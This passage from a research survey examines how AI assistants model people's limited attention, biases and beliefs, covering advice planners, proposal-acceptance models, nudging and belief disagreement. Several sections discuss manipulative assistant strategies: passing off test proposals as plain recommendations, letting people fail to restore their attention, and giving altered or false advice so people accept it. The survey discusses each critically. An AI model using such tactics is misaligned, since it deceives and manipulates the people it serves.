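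De Peuter and Kaski ran this task 20 times. They also tested versions of the adviser that assumed a fixed bias instead of inferring it.

| Kind of assistance | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Automation that hands back control when unsure | 163.1 |
| Learning from the person, then automation | 165.6 |
| Advice, assuming everyone is pessimistic | 173.3 |
| Advice combined with automation | 175.0 |
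| Advice, assuming nobody is biased | 175.5 |
| Advice, assuming everyone is optimistic | 179.9 |
| Advice, inferring the bias | 185.5 |
| Automation that knows the person's true rewards | 187.6 |

Advice came within about 2 points of an assistant that knew exactly what the person wanted, but it involved the person at every step. Automation did better for people who wanted to take part in only a few decisions. From 19 interactions until the end of the episode, the hybrid was ahead for the same amount of the person's effort.

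Ignoring the bias lowered the score by 10 points, about 16% of the 61.8 points that advice added, so most of the benefit came from having a competent adviser at all. In the day-trip task, the adviser that inferred the anchoring bias identified it with 95% accuracy after two interactions. Assuming that nobody was anchored, or that everybody was, produced significantly worse trips, but only after 11 interactions, because until then the best places to add were nearby anyway.

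These figures come from simulated people who took advice exactly as the user model assumed. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that nobody is likely to build a perfect model of a real person, and they did not test what happens when the model is wrong.

### When a good proposal is too much to check

In the two-stage model, people compare any two options with equal ease. Checking a four-thousand-line refactor is much harder than checking a small patch, and this is the difference that Zhu and colleagues model in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*. The assistant proposes a new version of the work, which the person accepts or rejects. They accept with probability

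P(accept) = 1/(1 + exp(−k[ΔV − ρg(d)])).

Here ΔV is how much the person would gain from the change, and d is how far the changed version is from the current one. The function g converts distance into difficulty, ρ sets how much difficulty matters to this person, and k sets how reliably they respond. The product ρg(d) is the evaluation cost.

The formula follows from the Boltzmann rule with a default. A person who gave the proposal no thought would accept it with odds of exp(−kρg(d)), which are even for a tiny change and fall as the change grows. Considering the proposal's value multiplies these odds by exp(kΔV). In their main experiments, Zhu and colleagues set g(d) = d² because a moderately larger edit can be disproportionately harder to check.

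Software projects provide some evidence of this burden. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) written by five AI coding agents. The ones that maintainers did not merge tended to be modestly larger. One reviewer complained, "This is a LOT to review". But the unmerged changes also failed more automated checks, so some of the larger ones may have been rejected for their faults. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that most rejections were due to the project's circumstances or the size of the change, rather than flaws in the code.

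Researchers have not settled how the size of a change affects its chance of acceptance. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis in which every studied agent's larger changes were less likely to be accepted, but *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies drawing largely on the same data disagree even about the direction of the effect.

A rejection may also be no evidence of what the person thinks. Ehsani and colleagues found that 228 of a sample of 600 rejected pull requests had received no meaningful human attention. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that other AI agents were the only reviewers of 59% of the agent-written pull requests with recorded reviews, although people may have looked without leaving a comment. An assistant that learned from rejections would need to allow for the chance that nobody had read the proposal.

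### The most informative proposal

A proposal has an even chance of acceptance when its value equals its evaluation cost, ΔV = ρg(d). Zhu and colleagues call this boundary the acceptance frontier. They then asked which distance reveals most about ρ, the person's sensitivity to difficulty. They measured this with Fisher information, which is high when a small change in an unknown number would noticeably change what an observer expects to see. For one response it equals

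k² × g(d)² × p(1 − p),

where p is the probability of acceptance. The factor g(d)² is small for nearby proposals, because anyone can check a tiny edit and their response hardly depends on ρ. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half and nearly zero when the response is almost certain.

Zhu and colleagues proved that the most informative proposal always lies beyond the frontier, where the person is more likely to reject it than accept it. The proof compares two factors, p(1 − p) and g(d)². Before the frontier, both are smaller than at the frontier, so the peak can't be there. At the frontier, p(1 − p) is at its maximum and therefore flat, while g(d)² is still rising, so a slightly more distant proposal is more informative. Far beyond the frontier, rejection becomes nearly certain and the information falls towards zero. The proof assumes that difficulty keeps growing with distance and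 eventually outpaces the value gained.

In their example, g(d) = d², k = 1, ρ = 0.5, and a proposal at distance d is worth d to the person. The frontier is at distance 2, where d = 0.5d².

| Distance | Value gained | Evaluation cost | Chance of acceptance | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 18% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2% | 4.5 |
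| 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0.06% | 0.3 |

The person's response is most informative near distance 3, where it provides about three times as much information as on the frontier. At distance 1, someone who finds checking easier (ρ = 0.3) would accept 67% of the time, compared with 62% for this person, so the response barely distinguishes them. The gap is much larger at distance 3, where the acceptance rates would be 57% and 18%.

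This result concerns only what a response reveals about ρ when the assistant knows the proposal's value to the person. If the assistant is also unsure of the value, a rejection becomes ambiguous again. Zhu and colleagues therefore have their assistant use Bayes-adaptive planning over two steps, with a joint belief about the person's preferences, ρ and k, instead of seeking out the most informative distance.

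### Testing the planner

Zhu and colleagues tested this planner on simulated people in two small tasks. The first is a map where a shared two-step path leads to four branches of four steps each. The person wants to reach the end of one branch, but the assistant isn't told which, and it has five proposals. In the main condition, the end of the right branch is worth 9.5, and every step along a wrong branch makes things worse.

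With ρ = 0.3, proposing the end of a branch from the start has an evaluation cost of 0.3 × 6² = 10.8. The assistant has a one-in-four chance of picking the right branch, and even then the person accepts only 21% of the time. If the assistant instead proposes just the first step of the right branch, the value is 3.5 and the evaluation cost is 2.7, so the person accepts 69% of the time.

An assistant that considered only its next proposal kept suggesting the far end of a branch until its last attempt, and the person rarely accepted. It reached the right end in 21.5% of runs. The two-step planner proposed closer points and succeeded in 51.5%. An assistant that knew everything about the person succeeded in 99%.

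Anticipating what it would learn does not explain this gain. Another version of the planner also looked two steps ahead, but planned as if it would learn nothing from the first response. It still learned from real responses as they arrived, and it succeeded in 76.5% of runs, 25 percentage points more than the full method. Zhu and colleagues suggest that ordinary proposals in this task were already informative, which made planning for information partly redundant. That could explain why the full method did no better, but not why it did so much worse.

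The full method also offered little or no gain in some conditions. When ρ was 0.18, people could check distant proposals well enough for the best one-step planner to do at least as well. When the shared path was worth more to everyone, simple suggestions along that path worked nearly as well.

The second task isolates the value of learning. The assistant has two proposals and doesn't know which of two goals the person prefers. The preferred goal is worth 5 and the other 4, so the person usually accepts either one, and accepting reveals little about which they prefer. Each goal has a halfway point, worth 1 if it leads to the preferred goal and −3 otherwise. With ρ = 0.5 and k = 1, the person accepts the right halfway point 62% of the time and the wrong one 3% of the time. If they accept, the assistant can be about 95% sure which goal they prefer.

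The two-step planner began with a halfway point in every run and reached the preferred goal in 81.5% of them. The one-step planner always began with a goal and succeeded in 55.0%, and the planner that ignored future learning succeeded in 55.5%. In this task, the gain therefore came from planning to learn. The gain in the value of the final result was much smaller, from 4.53 to 4.73, because the wrong goal was nearly as good as the right one. When the wrong halfway point was worth −1 instead of −3, responses to it were less informative, so the two-step planner stopped using halfway points and lost its advantage.

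### Proposals that are partly tests

Suggesting the halfway point also tests the person. Before the person responds, the assistant thinks the halfway point is equally likely to be worth 1 or −3, so on average it expects the change to make things worse. Proposing it makes sense only because the person will almost certainly reject it if it is wrong. Such a test therefore relies on the same condition as bad advice, except that the assistant knows in advance that the suggestion may be bad.

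It also takes up the person's time. In Zhu and colleagues' model, the effort of evaluating a proposal makes people less likely to accept it, but the assistant's objective counts only the value of the final result. If the person spends an hour checking a change and then rejects it, the assistant loses only one of its limited number of proposals. In the second task, the one-step planner finished after a single proposal in nearly half the runs, while the testing planner always needed two. If each inspection were counted as a loss to the person of more than about 0.4, the extra checking would outweigh the 0.2 gained.

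Neither Zhu and colleagues nor De Peuter and Kaski model whether the person knows that a suggestion is partly a test. Their simulated people respond only to what the suggestion is worth to them and, in Zhu and colleagues' model, to how hard it is to check. Real people may also wonder why the assistant made the suggestion. If they think it is the assistant's best judgement, they may accept it out of trust, even when it is wrong for them. If this trust led people to accept right and wrong halfway points equally often, the assistant would learn nothing from their answers.

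An assistant could avoid this by telling the programmer what it is doing, for example, "I'm not sure which structure you prefer, so here is a small piece of one." Such a test involves no false information about the world, unlike the forced failures that Biechy and colleagues studied, but presenting it as a plain recommendation would mislead the programmer about what the assistant thinks. If the assistant is open about the test, however, the programmer may reject an acceptable change to teach it something, as a passenger might with an override.

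### When to hold back advice

People can tire of even good suggestions. A driver who hears a collision warning every time they park in their own garage may stop listening to warnings. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, treat this as a planning problem where the assistant decides at each step whether to give advice. Withholding a recommendation is different from hiding facts about the task.

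In the model, a person makes a series of decisions, some familiar and some unfamiliar. Without help, they get all of the familiar ones right and 30% of the unfamiliar ones. The assistant's advice is always correct, but the person follows it only with probability θ, which represents their engagement. Each time they receive advice and would have been right anyway, θ falls by 30%. When they make a mistake, or the advice saves them from one, θ moves 30% of the way back towards 1. The assistant can't observe θ and has to infer it from the person's decisions.

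Five unnecessary pieces of advice reduce engagement from 1 to 0.7⁵, or 0.17. If an unfamiliar decision comes next, the person gets it right with probability 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.3 = 0.42. If the assistant had stayed silent during the familiar decisions, the person would have followed its advice on the unfamiliar one and been right.

In one illustrative run of 100 decisions, 91% were correct with the planning assistant, compared with 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. In the main comparison, its lead over constant advice was smaller, at 86.6% to 83.6%, and 65.1% of decisions were correct without advice. When people got only 70% or 80% of the familiar decisions right, the best plan was to advise every time. The lead also nearly disappeared when people were fairly good at unfamiliar decisions or when the two kinds of decision alternated at random. In most settings, the planner advised on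 about half of the decisions, roughly the same share as were unfamiliar. Advising only on unfamiliar decisions might have worked as well, but Steyvers and Mayer did not test that rule.

Steyvers and Mayer's model also gives the assistant a small incentive to let people fail, because someone who makes a mistake without help is more attentive afterwards. They had no behavioural data to show whether real people behave this way.

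*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) suggests that when an AI sometimes withholds advice, the effect on whether people accept its later advice depends on the person. In the main study, 455 people made eight financial decisions, choosing first and then seeing what an AI recommended. One group received advice every time. The other group knew that the AI would advise selectively, and received no advice on two of the middle decisions. The researchers picked these two at random, so withholding advice did not make the remaining advice better. They then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions.

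| How people rated their own financial skill | Constant advice | Selective advice |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant, although the fall among less confident people was not significant by itself. When confident people's first answer was wrong, those who received constant advice became less willing to switch as the experiment went on. Those who received selective advice did not, so selective advice seems to have prevented a decline. The effect depended on how skilled people believed they were, since their actual accuracy did not predict it.

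Confident people also reported about 20% less mental effort under selective advice, while the others reported no change. Wolczynski and colleagues think this relief explains the effect, but in their analysis it accounted for only about 2.3 percentage points of the difference in acceptance. Because they measured effort after the decisions, they describe the evidence as consistent with their explanation, not proof of it. An assistant that followed Steyvers and Mayer's model with everyone could lose the attention of less confident people, who may rely on its advice most.

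## How far results with simulated people carry over to real ones

Steyvers and Mayer's simulated people all lost and regained interest in advice by the same rule, but the real people in Wolczynski and colleagues' study differed in how they responded to selective advice. A simulation can't reveal such a difference unless its designers build it in. The planner results from Çelikok and colleagues, De Peuter and Kaski, and Zhu and colleagues all come from well-specified simulations, in which the simulated people follow the assistant's user model exactly.

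### What a well-specified simulation can show

Such a simulation tests the planner on the assumption that the user model is right. It can show whether a person's behaviour would reveal enough to identify their limits, and how much an assistant could gain by using that information. Failures are especially informative because errors in the user model can't have caused them. When Zhu and colleagues' planner did worse on the map task than a version that ignored what it would learn, the problem had to be in the planning.

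We learn less about real people from a success in simulation, because the test could not have shown that they differ from the model. Çelikok and colleagues openly assume that each side has a "sufficiently useful model" of the other. Evidence for one part of a user model doesn't show that people match the whole model either. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which people preferred the status quo more strongly when the proposed change was larger. That supports a penalty that grows with the size of the change, but people might still not follow the particular formula.

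### How an assistant becomes confidently wrong

Suppose an assistant proposes a refactor to a programmer in small pieces. It assumes the programmer can only be willing, accepting each proposal with probability 0.8, or unwilling, accepting each with probability 0.2. The real programmer is willing but overlooks nine out of ten proposals. The assistant records each overlooked proposal as a rejection, so the true chance of acceptance is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

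The programmer rejects the first five slices. A rejection is four times as likely from an unwilling programmer as from a willing one, so if the two were equally likely at first, the odds that the programmer is unwilling are now 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. The assistant is now 99.9% sure that the programmer is unwilling, which is false, and further proposals will usually make it surer. In the long run, Bayesian updating converges on the candidate from which the true response probabilities have the smallest KL divergence. That divergence is 0.06 for the unwilling programmer and 1.22 for the willing one.

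Adding a third candidate, a willing programmer who overlooks most proposals, would change the result. If all three were equally likely at first, the probability after five rejections would be 0.67 for the inattentive programmer and 0.33 for the unwilling one. The assistant would then have good reason to ask whether the programmer had seen the proposals.

A simulation that drew its programmers only from the two original candidates would never reveal the error. The assistant could notice it by comparing its favoured candidate's predictions with what happens. An unwilling programmer would accept about 20 slices out of 100, while this one accepts about 8. Applying Bayes' rule would not reveal this mismatch, because the rule compares the candidates only with each other.

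### Advice that people are more willing to take

A study with real people can test whether they recognise good advice. In *When Suboptimal Rules*, Elmalech, Sarne and colleagues (2015) had 300 people each play one of two games whose correct answers seem wrong to most people. In each game, 50 people played without advice, 50 received the best advice, and 50 received advice that the researchers had moved towards what people would find intuitive.

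In the first game, the player offers to buy a company. Its value to the seller is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the seller knows it. The company is worth x times as much to the buyer. The seller accepts any offer above the company's value, so if the seller accepts an offer of 60, the company is worth 30 to them on average. With x = 1.6, it is worth 48 to the buyer, who has paid 60 and lost 12. The seller accepts 60% of the time, which makes the expected loss 7.2. The general formula for an offer O is

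expected profit = (O/100) × O(x − 2)/2.

The best offer is therefore 0 when x is below 2 and 100 when it is above. Without advice, only 3% of people made the best offer, and 36% offered 60 or more when x was 1.6.

The altered advice reduced expected profit only slightly. At x = 1.6, the adviser suggested about 11 instead of 0, which has an expected loss of 0.23. At x = 2.4, it suggested about 92 instead of 100, which lowers the expected profit from 20 to 16.8.

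| Share of offers within 10 of the best one | x below 2 | x above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best advice | 35% | 43% |
| Altered advice | 40% | 64% |

At x = 1 and x = 3, both advisers suggested the same offer, but people who received the altered advice in the other rounds still made better offers. Elmalech and colleagues think these people had come to trust their adviser more.

In the second game, people estimated the probability that at least two students in a class share a birthday, which is 86% for a class of 38. Depending on the size of the class, 28–38% of people who were given the correct probability still answered more than 20 percentage points away from it. That share fell to 16–32% when the adviser gave people a false probability instead, which an honest assistant might not be willing to do.

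In both games, the researchers found statistically significant differences among the three groups. That result also reflects the large difference between having advice and having none, so it is weaker evidence that altered advice beats the best advice.

The case for altering advice is that an adviser should consider both how good its advice is and how likely the person is to take it. Suppose a person would take the best advice, worth 10, with probability 0.35, and a compromise, worth 9, with probability 0.6. If they would earn nothing by ignoring the adviser, the compromise is better, with an expected value of 5.4 rather than 3.5. But if they would earn 8 on their own, the best advice is better, because it adds 0.35 × 2 = 0.7 on average and the compromise adds 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Elmalech and colleagues' simplified rule multiplies the value of the advice by the chance of acceptance. It leaves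 out what the person would have earned anyway, so it can compromise too much.

Their results fit De Peuter and Kaski's assumption that people judge a suggestion by how good it looks to them. But the researchers chose the altered advice by hand and gave everyone in a group the same advice for the same problem, so the experiment did not test whether an assistant can work out what looks good to a particular person.

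### Nudges chosen with a model of costly attention

*Optimal nudging* (Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths, 2020) used a formal model of the user to choose nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option available. The model treats thinking as a series of steps, each of which improves the person's beliefs but takes effort. A nudge reduces the effort that some of these steps take.

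In a task designed to make the steps of a decision visible, 150 people each chose repeatedly among six gambles whose payoffs depended on the colour of a ball drawn at random. Some payoffs were hidden, and uncovering one took between one and four clicks, at a cost of one point per click. A program could reduce the total clicking costs in each problem by up to six points. It predicted how a person would respond to different reductions, assuming that people choose each click as if they had to decide immediately afterwards. It then picked the reductions with the highest predicted payoff after clicking costs.

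Everyone faced some problems with these reductions and some with random ones. They earned an average of 89.66 points with the chosen reductions and 81.55 with the random ones. Of the 8.11 points gained, 7.60 came from better choices and 0.51 from less clicking.

The program knew the hidden payoffs, so some of this gain may have come from pointing people to useful facts, which doesn't require a model of attention. The later paper *Optimal nudging for cognitively bounded agents* (2023) extends the method and reports that nudges chosen with the model improved people's decisions more than intuitive rules did. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) give human scores from an experiment of this kind, in which people chose among baskets of prizes and were shown six hidden values at the start of each problem. People averaged 163 points when the six values were random,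 170 when three were random and three were the most extreme, and 175 when the model chose all six. A simple rule that used the hidden values therefore produced 7 of the 12 points gained, and the model added 5.

The model also accounted for how people respond to more familiar nudges, such as default options, suggestions and highlighted information. In the human data that Cherep and colleagues report, people chose a basket 88% of the time when it was the default and 51% when it was not. When the display highlighted one kind of prize, 94% of people looked at that kind first if it was the most valuable, but 57% did if it was not. People took account of whether the highlighting was useful, as someone who uses their attention carefully would.

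These experiments favour the model because the researchers set the cost of attention themselves and could see every step as a click. Outside the laboratory, an assistant would have to infer both the cost and the steps. Callaway and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the model leaves out how people may react to what they think a nudge is for.

A similar model can help people plan better on their own, without an assistant. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (2022), Callaway, Jain and colleagues built a tutor for a game in which people plan a three-step route and pay to uncover the rewards along it. The largest gains and losses lie at the end, so the best strategy starts by inspecting the final destinations. For each click, the tutor calculated how much worse that click was than the best one available, imposed a proportional delay, and showed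 what the person should have done.

People who had trained with the tutor later scored 94.4 without it, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is the best possible play. Those who had practised without feedback scored 77.0, and those who had received feedback only on their moves scored 73.5. The benefit carried over to a harder five-step game, where the scores were 74.6, 57.5 and 57.0 respectively, and in a further experiment it lasted at least a day. The tutor taught everyone the strategy that is best when looking ahead carries a known penalty, and didn't estimate anyone's individual limits.

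### A building assistant tested with people

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistance game on a much larger problem. A person and an assistant build a house together in the video game Minecraft, and only the person can see the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, so the assistant can't store a probability for each one. It uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, then searches through possible futures using those predictions.

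Training the assistant required a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. In half the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped. They compared four kinds of user model with these recordings. Two used reinforcement learning to find a good way of building, and one of these approximated the Boltzmann choice rule. The third imitated the recorded actions, and the fourth combined imitation with planning ahead.

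| User model | Error in predicting people's actions when building alone | Share of the house built in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate Boltzmann rule | 12.23 | 99% |
| Near-optimal planning | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The two reward-based models predicted people's actions badly and built far better than people do. Imitation predicted single actions well, but small errors accumulated and it built more slowly than real builders. Adding planning brought its speed close to theirs, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained their assistant with this combined model.

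They also trained one assistant with each of eight user models and tested each assistant with the other seven. The assistants trained with the two reward-based models did worst. This kind of test is cheaper than a study with people and can reveal when an assistant relies too heavily on one account of human behaviour, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the user models share.

In the human study, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the assistant, with a program trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper, in an order that varied between participants. They didn't know which kind of helper they had.

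Participants rated helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the assistant 3.1, the imitating program 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. The assistant also significantly reduced the number of blocks people had to place or break compared with building alone. Participants were impressed that the assistant learned from corrections. If someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant would remove others like them.

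The study shows that an assistant trained entirely with a simulated person can help real people, at least when the simulation is based on recordings of people. But the assistant inferred only what people wanted to build. Its user model could reflect differences in skill, but it did not separately estimate anyone's memory, foresight or attention. Participants also had the plan in front of them, so they had little chance to forget it or misjudge what they wanted. All 16 participants used the assistant trained with the combined model, so the evidence that the more rational user models produced worse assistants comes only from simulations.

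### Language models as user models

A designer who lacks recordings of people might ask a language model to predict what a person will do. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, compared such predictions with people's choices in 9,831 problems. Each problem offered two gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10, and at least 15 people had answered it.

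Liu and colleagues had language models predict people's choices between gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the gamble that pays more on average, while people's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule. The correlation between the predictions and people's choices was 0.61. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were less rational, but GPT-4o's were no closer to what people chose, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed to not use the probabilities at all. When GPT-4o was asked to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers were less rational and closer to human choices.

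They also tested the reverse task, inferring what someone likes from their choices. GPT-4o's conclusions correlated at 0.97 with those of human observers, because people, like GPT-4o, tend to assume that others choose rationally. An assistant could therefore misread someone's choices and still seem perceptive to anyone who checked its conclusions. But people don't always make this assumption. The raters in Evans and colleagues' study readily attributed Alice's choice of a doughnut to temptation.

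Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, while Cherep and colleagues gave the basket task to 14 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The second study measured the models' own choices, which matter to a designer who wants to use the models as simulated people. Most of the models followed nudges more than people did. Four accepted the default every time, while people accepted it 88% of the time. The strongest reasoning models did not differ significantly from people on this measure, but the result depended on how much they reasoned. GPT-5 accepted the default 99% of the time with minimal reasoning, but with medium reasoning it accepted the default less often than people did.

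These differences could be hard to see in the models' scores. With a default present, nearly all the models earned 175 to 179 points, while people earned 175. A designer who checked only the scores might conclude that the models were realistic test subjects, and then overestimate how readily people would follow an assistant's suggestions.

Training language models on human choices can improve their predictions. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier language model, trained on the same collection of gambles, that predicted people's choices about as well as simple machine-learning models built for the purpose. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues extended this approach with Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than existing cognitive models in nearly all of these experiments. Centaur is unrelated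 to the teams of a person and an AI that Çelikok and colleagues call centaurs.

Critics of Centaur, including the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, object that it can predict people's choices without sharing the limits that produce them. They report that it can recall far longer strings of digits than any person. If Centaur predicts what someone chooses but not when they forget, it is not a good way to predict whether a reminder would help them. It also has no separate numbers for what a person wants and how their thinking is limited, so an assistant would need another way to tell a limit from a preference.

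### Which components researchers have tested on people

| Component | Tested with real people? | What the test left out |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring a goal and acting on it | Yes, by Fern and colleagues and Laidlaw and colleagues | Estimating the person's limits |
| Inferring mistaken beliefs and correcting for them | Yes, by Reddy and colleagues | Unknown goals |
| Choosing nudges with a model of costly attention | Yes, by Callaway and colleagues | Inferring the cost of attention |
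| Adjusting advice so that people take it | Yes, by Elmalech and colleagues | Adapting to the individual |
| Inferring how fast someone forgets | Only in simulation | |
| Predicting overrides from a person's biases | Only in simulation | |
| Inferring goals and biases together, then advising | Only in simulation | |
| Using proposals to learn how much a person can check | Only in simulation | |

None of the studies with people had an assistant estimate someone's goals and limits together and then act on both. The closest is Reddy and colleagues' Lunar Lander experiment, but the program learned the players' beliefs from tasks whose goals it had been given.

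Researchers can test some claims on recorded human behaviour instead of running a new experiment. Corvelo Benz and colleagues used data from two studies with people to check their theory about learning when to trust an AI. This worked because, once the outcome of a decision is known, anyone can calculate what the other decision would have earned. The same calculation isn't possible for proposals, because a record that a programmer rejected a large refactor doesn't show whether they would have accepted a small part of it. Comparing the two requires a new experiment.

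Such an experiment would have to compare an assistant that infers people's limits with an otherwise identical one that does not. In De Peuter and Kaski's simulated inventory task, advice added 61.8 points, of which only 10 came from inferring the person's bias. If results varied equally in both comparisons, detecting the 10-point difference would take about 38 times as many people as detecting the whole benefit, because the number required rises with the square of the ratio between the two effects. A study with 16 people can show that an assistant helps, but it would probably be far too small to show that the assistant helps because it models their limits.

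## When assistant and person disagree about the facts

In the override experiments of Çelikok and colleagues, the assistant and the simulated person could both see the whole state of the world. The simulated people might misjudge what a move would do, but they always knew where they were and whether the shelter was standing. In many tasks, part of the state is hidden. A programmer and an assistant who want the same working program and have read the same test results may still disagree about which module contains the bug, because one of them trusts the tests more.

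Çelikok and colleagues call this the belief alignment problem. Two agents with the same history and goals can hold different beliefs if they disagree about how the world changes or how reliable the evidence is. A good action by the assistant can then look bad to the person, who overrides it. Çelikok and colleagues analysed the problem mathematically and illustrated it with an example, but ran no experiments on it.

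### The rover and the rocks

Their example is RockSample, which researchers often use to test POMDP planners. A rover earns a reward for collecting good rocks and a penalty for collecting bad ones. It knows where the rocks are but not which are good. It can measure any rock from anywhere, with more noise at greater distances. According to *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014), a reading from distance d is correct with probability

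(1 + 2^(−d/d₀))/2,

where a larger d₀ means a better sensor. Directly on top of a rock, the reading is always correct.

Suppose the assistant knows that d₀ is 33 squares, while the person thinks it is 1.5. (The numbers in this example are illustrative.) For a rock five squares away, the assistant expects the sensor to be right 95% of the time and the person expects 55%. So the assistant wants to measure every rock from the starting corner and visit only the good ones, while the person wants to drive to each rock and measure it there.

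The assistant and the person both start with a probability of 0.5 that the rock is good. Each "good" reading multiplies the assistant's odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19, and the person's by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. The belief gap is the KL divergence of the assistant's belief from the person's.

| "Good" readings in a row | Assistant's probability | Person's probability | Belief gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
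| 1 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.997 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 5 | over 0.999 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 10 | over 0.999 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 15 | over 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The person needs 15 readings to become as confident as the assistant was after one. The first two readings widen the gap, because the assistant draws a much stronger conclusion from them. A real sensor would also occasionally give a "bad" reading, which would cancel out a "good" one, so the person would need closer to 17 readings on average.

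### When beliefs move closer together

A belief can change in two ways at each step: the world may change, and a new observation may arrive. Çelikok and colleagues' Lemma 6.3 concerns changes in the world when actions have no random effects. Let **T** be the matrix that describes where an action leads from each state, and let b_A and b_P be the assistant's and the person's beliefs. If the rank of **T** equals the number of states, then

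KL(**T**b_A ‖ **T**b_P) = KL(b_A ‖ b_P).

Full rank means that no two states lead to the same next state, so the action only moves the probabilities around and the gap stays the same. Driving the rover changes its position, but a good rock stays good, so the disagreement about it remains. An action that crushed a rock whether it was good or bad would merge two states, which could end the disagreement. An action must merge states to shrink the gap in this way, but merging them doesn't guarantee that the gap will shrink.

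Theorem 6.4 covers both kinds of change. It assumes that the two sides agree about how the world changes and that the assistant is right about the sensor. If D is the gap now and D′ is the gap after the next step, then on average

D′ ≤ (1 − α)D + 3v√ε − [vD / (√2 log(1/μ))]².

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **α, the minimal mixing rate**, measures how quickly the world makes old disagreements irrelevant. For each pair of states, it adds up the overlap between the probabilities of where they lead, then takes the smallest total. Suppose that at each step there is a 30% chance that something replaces the rock with a random one. Then α is 0.3, and this change alone shrinks the gap by at least 30%. But the two sides agree more only because both now know less. In RockSample, α is zero.
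- **v, the value of observation**, measures how well an observation distinguishes between states. It is 0 if observations reveal nothing and 1 if they reveal the state completely. For a single rock and a sensor that is right 95% of the time, it is 0.9.
- **ε, the error in the person's observation model**, is an upper limit on the KL divergence between how the sensor behaves and how the person thinks it behaves. In the example it is 0.41. The second term, 3v√ε, allows the gap to grow because the person misreads the evidence.
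- **μ** is the lowest probability that either side gives to any state. It appears in the third term, which represents how much the evidence pulls the two beliefs together. This pull is stronger when observations are informative and the gap is large, and weaker when either side has nearly ruled something out.

A higher value of observation therefore increases both the second and third terms, so better evidence can make beliefs diverge as well as converge.

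The theorem gives only an upper limit, which is loose here. For the first reading, it allows a gap of up to 1.73, while the actual gap is 0.41. It also can't guarantee that the gap will shrink in this example. The gap can never exceed log(1/μ), so the third term is at most v²/2. With α at zero, this outweighs the second term only if ε is below v²/36, or 0.0225. That would require the person to believe already that the sensor is between about 89% and 98% accurate. Yet the table shows that a person who believes it is 55% accurate comes to agree after enough consistent readings.

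The theorem also covers only one step, so it doesn't show that repeated observations will bring the two sides into agreement. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2007) did prove a long-run result in *The Value of Observation for Monitoring Dynamic Systems*, which introduced the value of observation. They compared a correct belief with one based on a slightly wrong model. The expected gap eventually falls to a nonzero level that depends on the model's error. Their proof also requires the mistaken agent to mix a little uniform uncertainty into its belief after every update, so that it never becomes too sure to change its mind. The person in Çelikok and colleagues' analysis doesn't do this.

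### When persuasion costs more than it saves

In RockSample, driving around doesn't bring the assistant's and the person's beliefs closer together, so the assistant can persuade the person only by taking more measurements, which takes time. Suppose visiting a rock is a ten-step round trip, and the assistant wants to skip it after a first reading of "bad". If the person will agree only when they are 95% sure it is bad, the assistant needs 15 "bad" readings. At one step each, persuading the person takes five steps longer than the trip. If the trip took 40 steps, persuading them would save 25.

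The assistant doesn't have to resolve the disagreement completely. The person will allow the assistant's plan once they expect to lose less from it than the penalty for overriding it. If they would let the assistant skip the rock when they were 80% sure, seven readings would be enough and would save three steps.

Çelikok and colleagues also suggest that the person might not let the rover pick up a good rock that it had measured only from a distance. One more reading, taken on top of the rock, would settle that disagreement. Disagreements about which rocks to skip are harder to settle, because the only way to be certain is to make the trip that the assistant wants to avoid.

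These calculations assume that the person never changes their mind about the sensor, but someone who saw 15 identical readings might reconsider. A 55% sensor would produce such a run about once in 7,500 attempts, while a 95% sensor would do so nearly half the time. Suppose the person initially gives a 10% chance that the sensor is right 95% of the time. Seven "good" readings then raise their probability that the rock is good to 0.96 and leave them 80% sure that the sensor is accurate. For the next rock, a single "good" reading raises their probability that it is good to 0.87. Çelikok and colleagues leave people who learn in this way to future work, but the example suggests that correcting the person's view of the sensor is more efficient than persuading them about each rock.

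### Explaining the difference between two models

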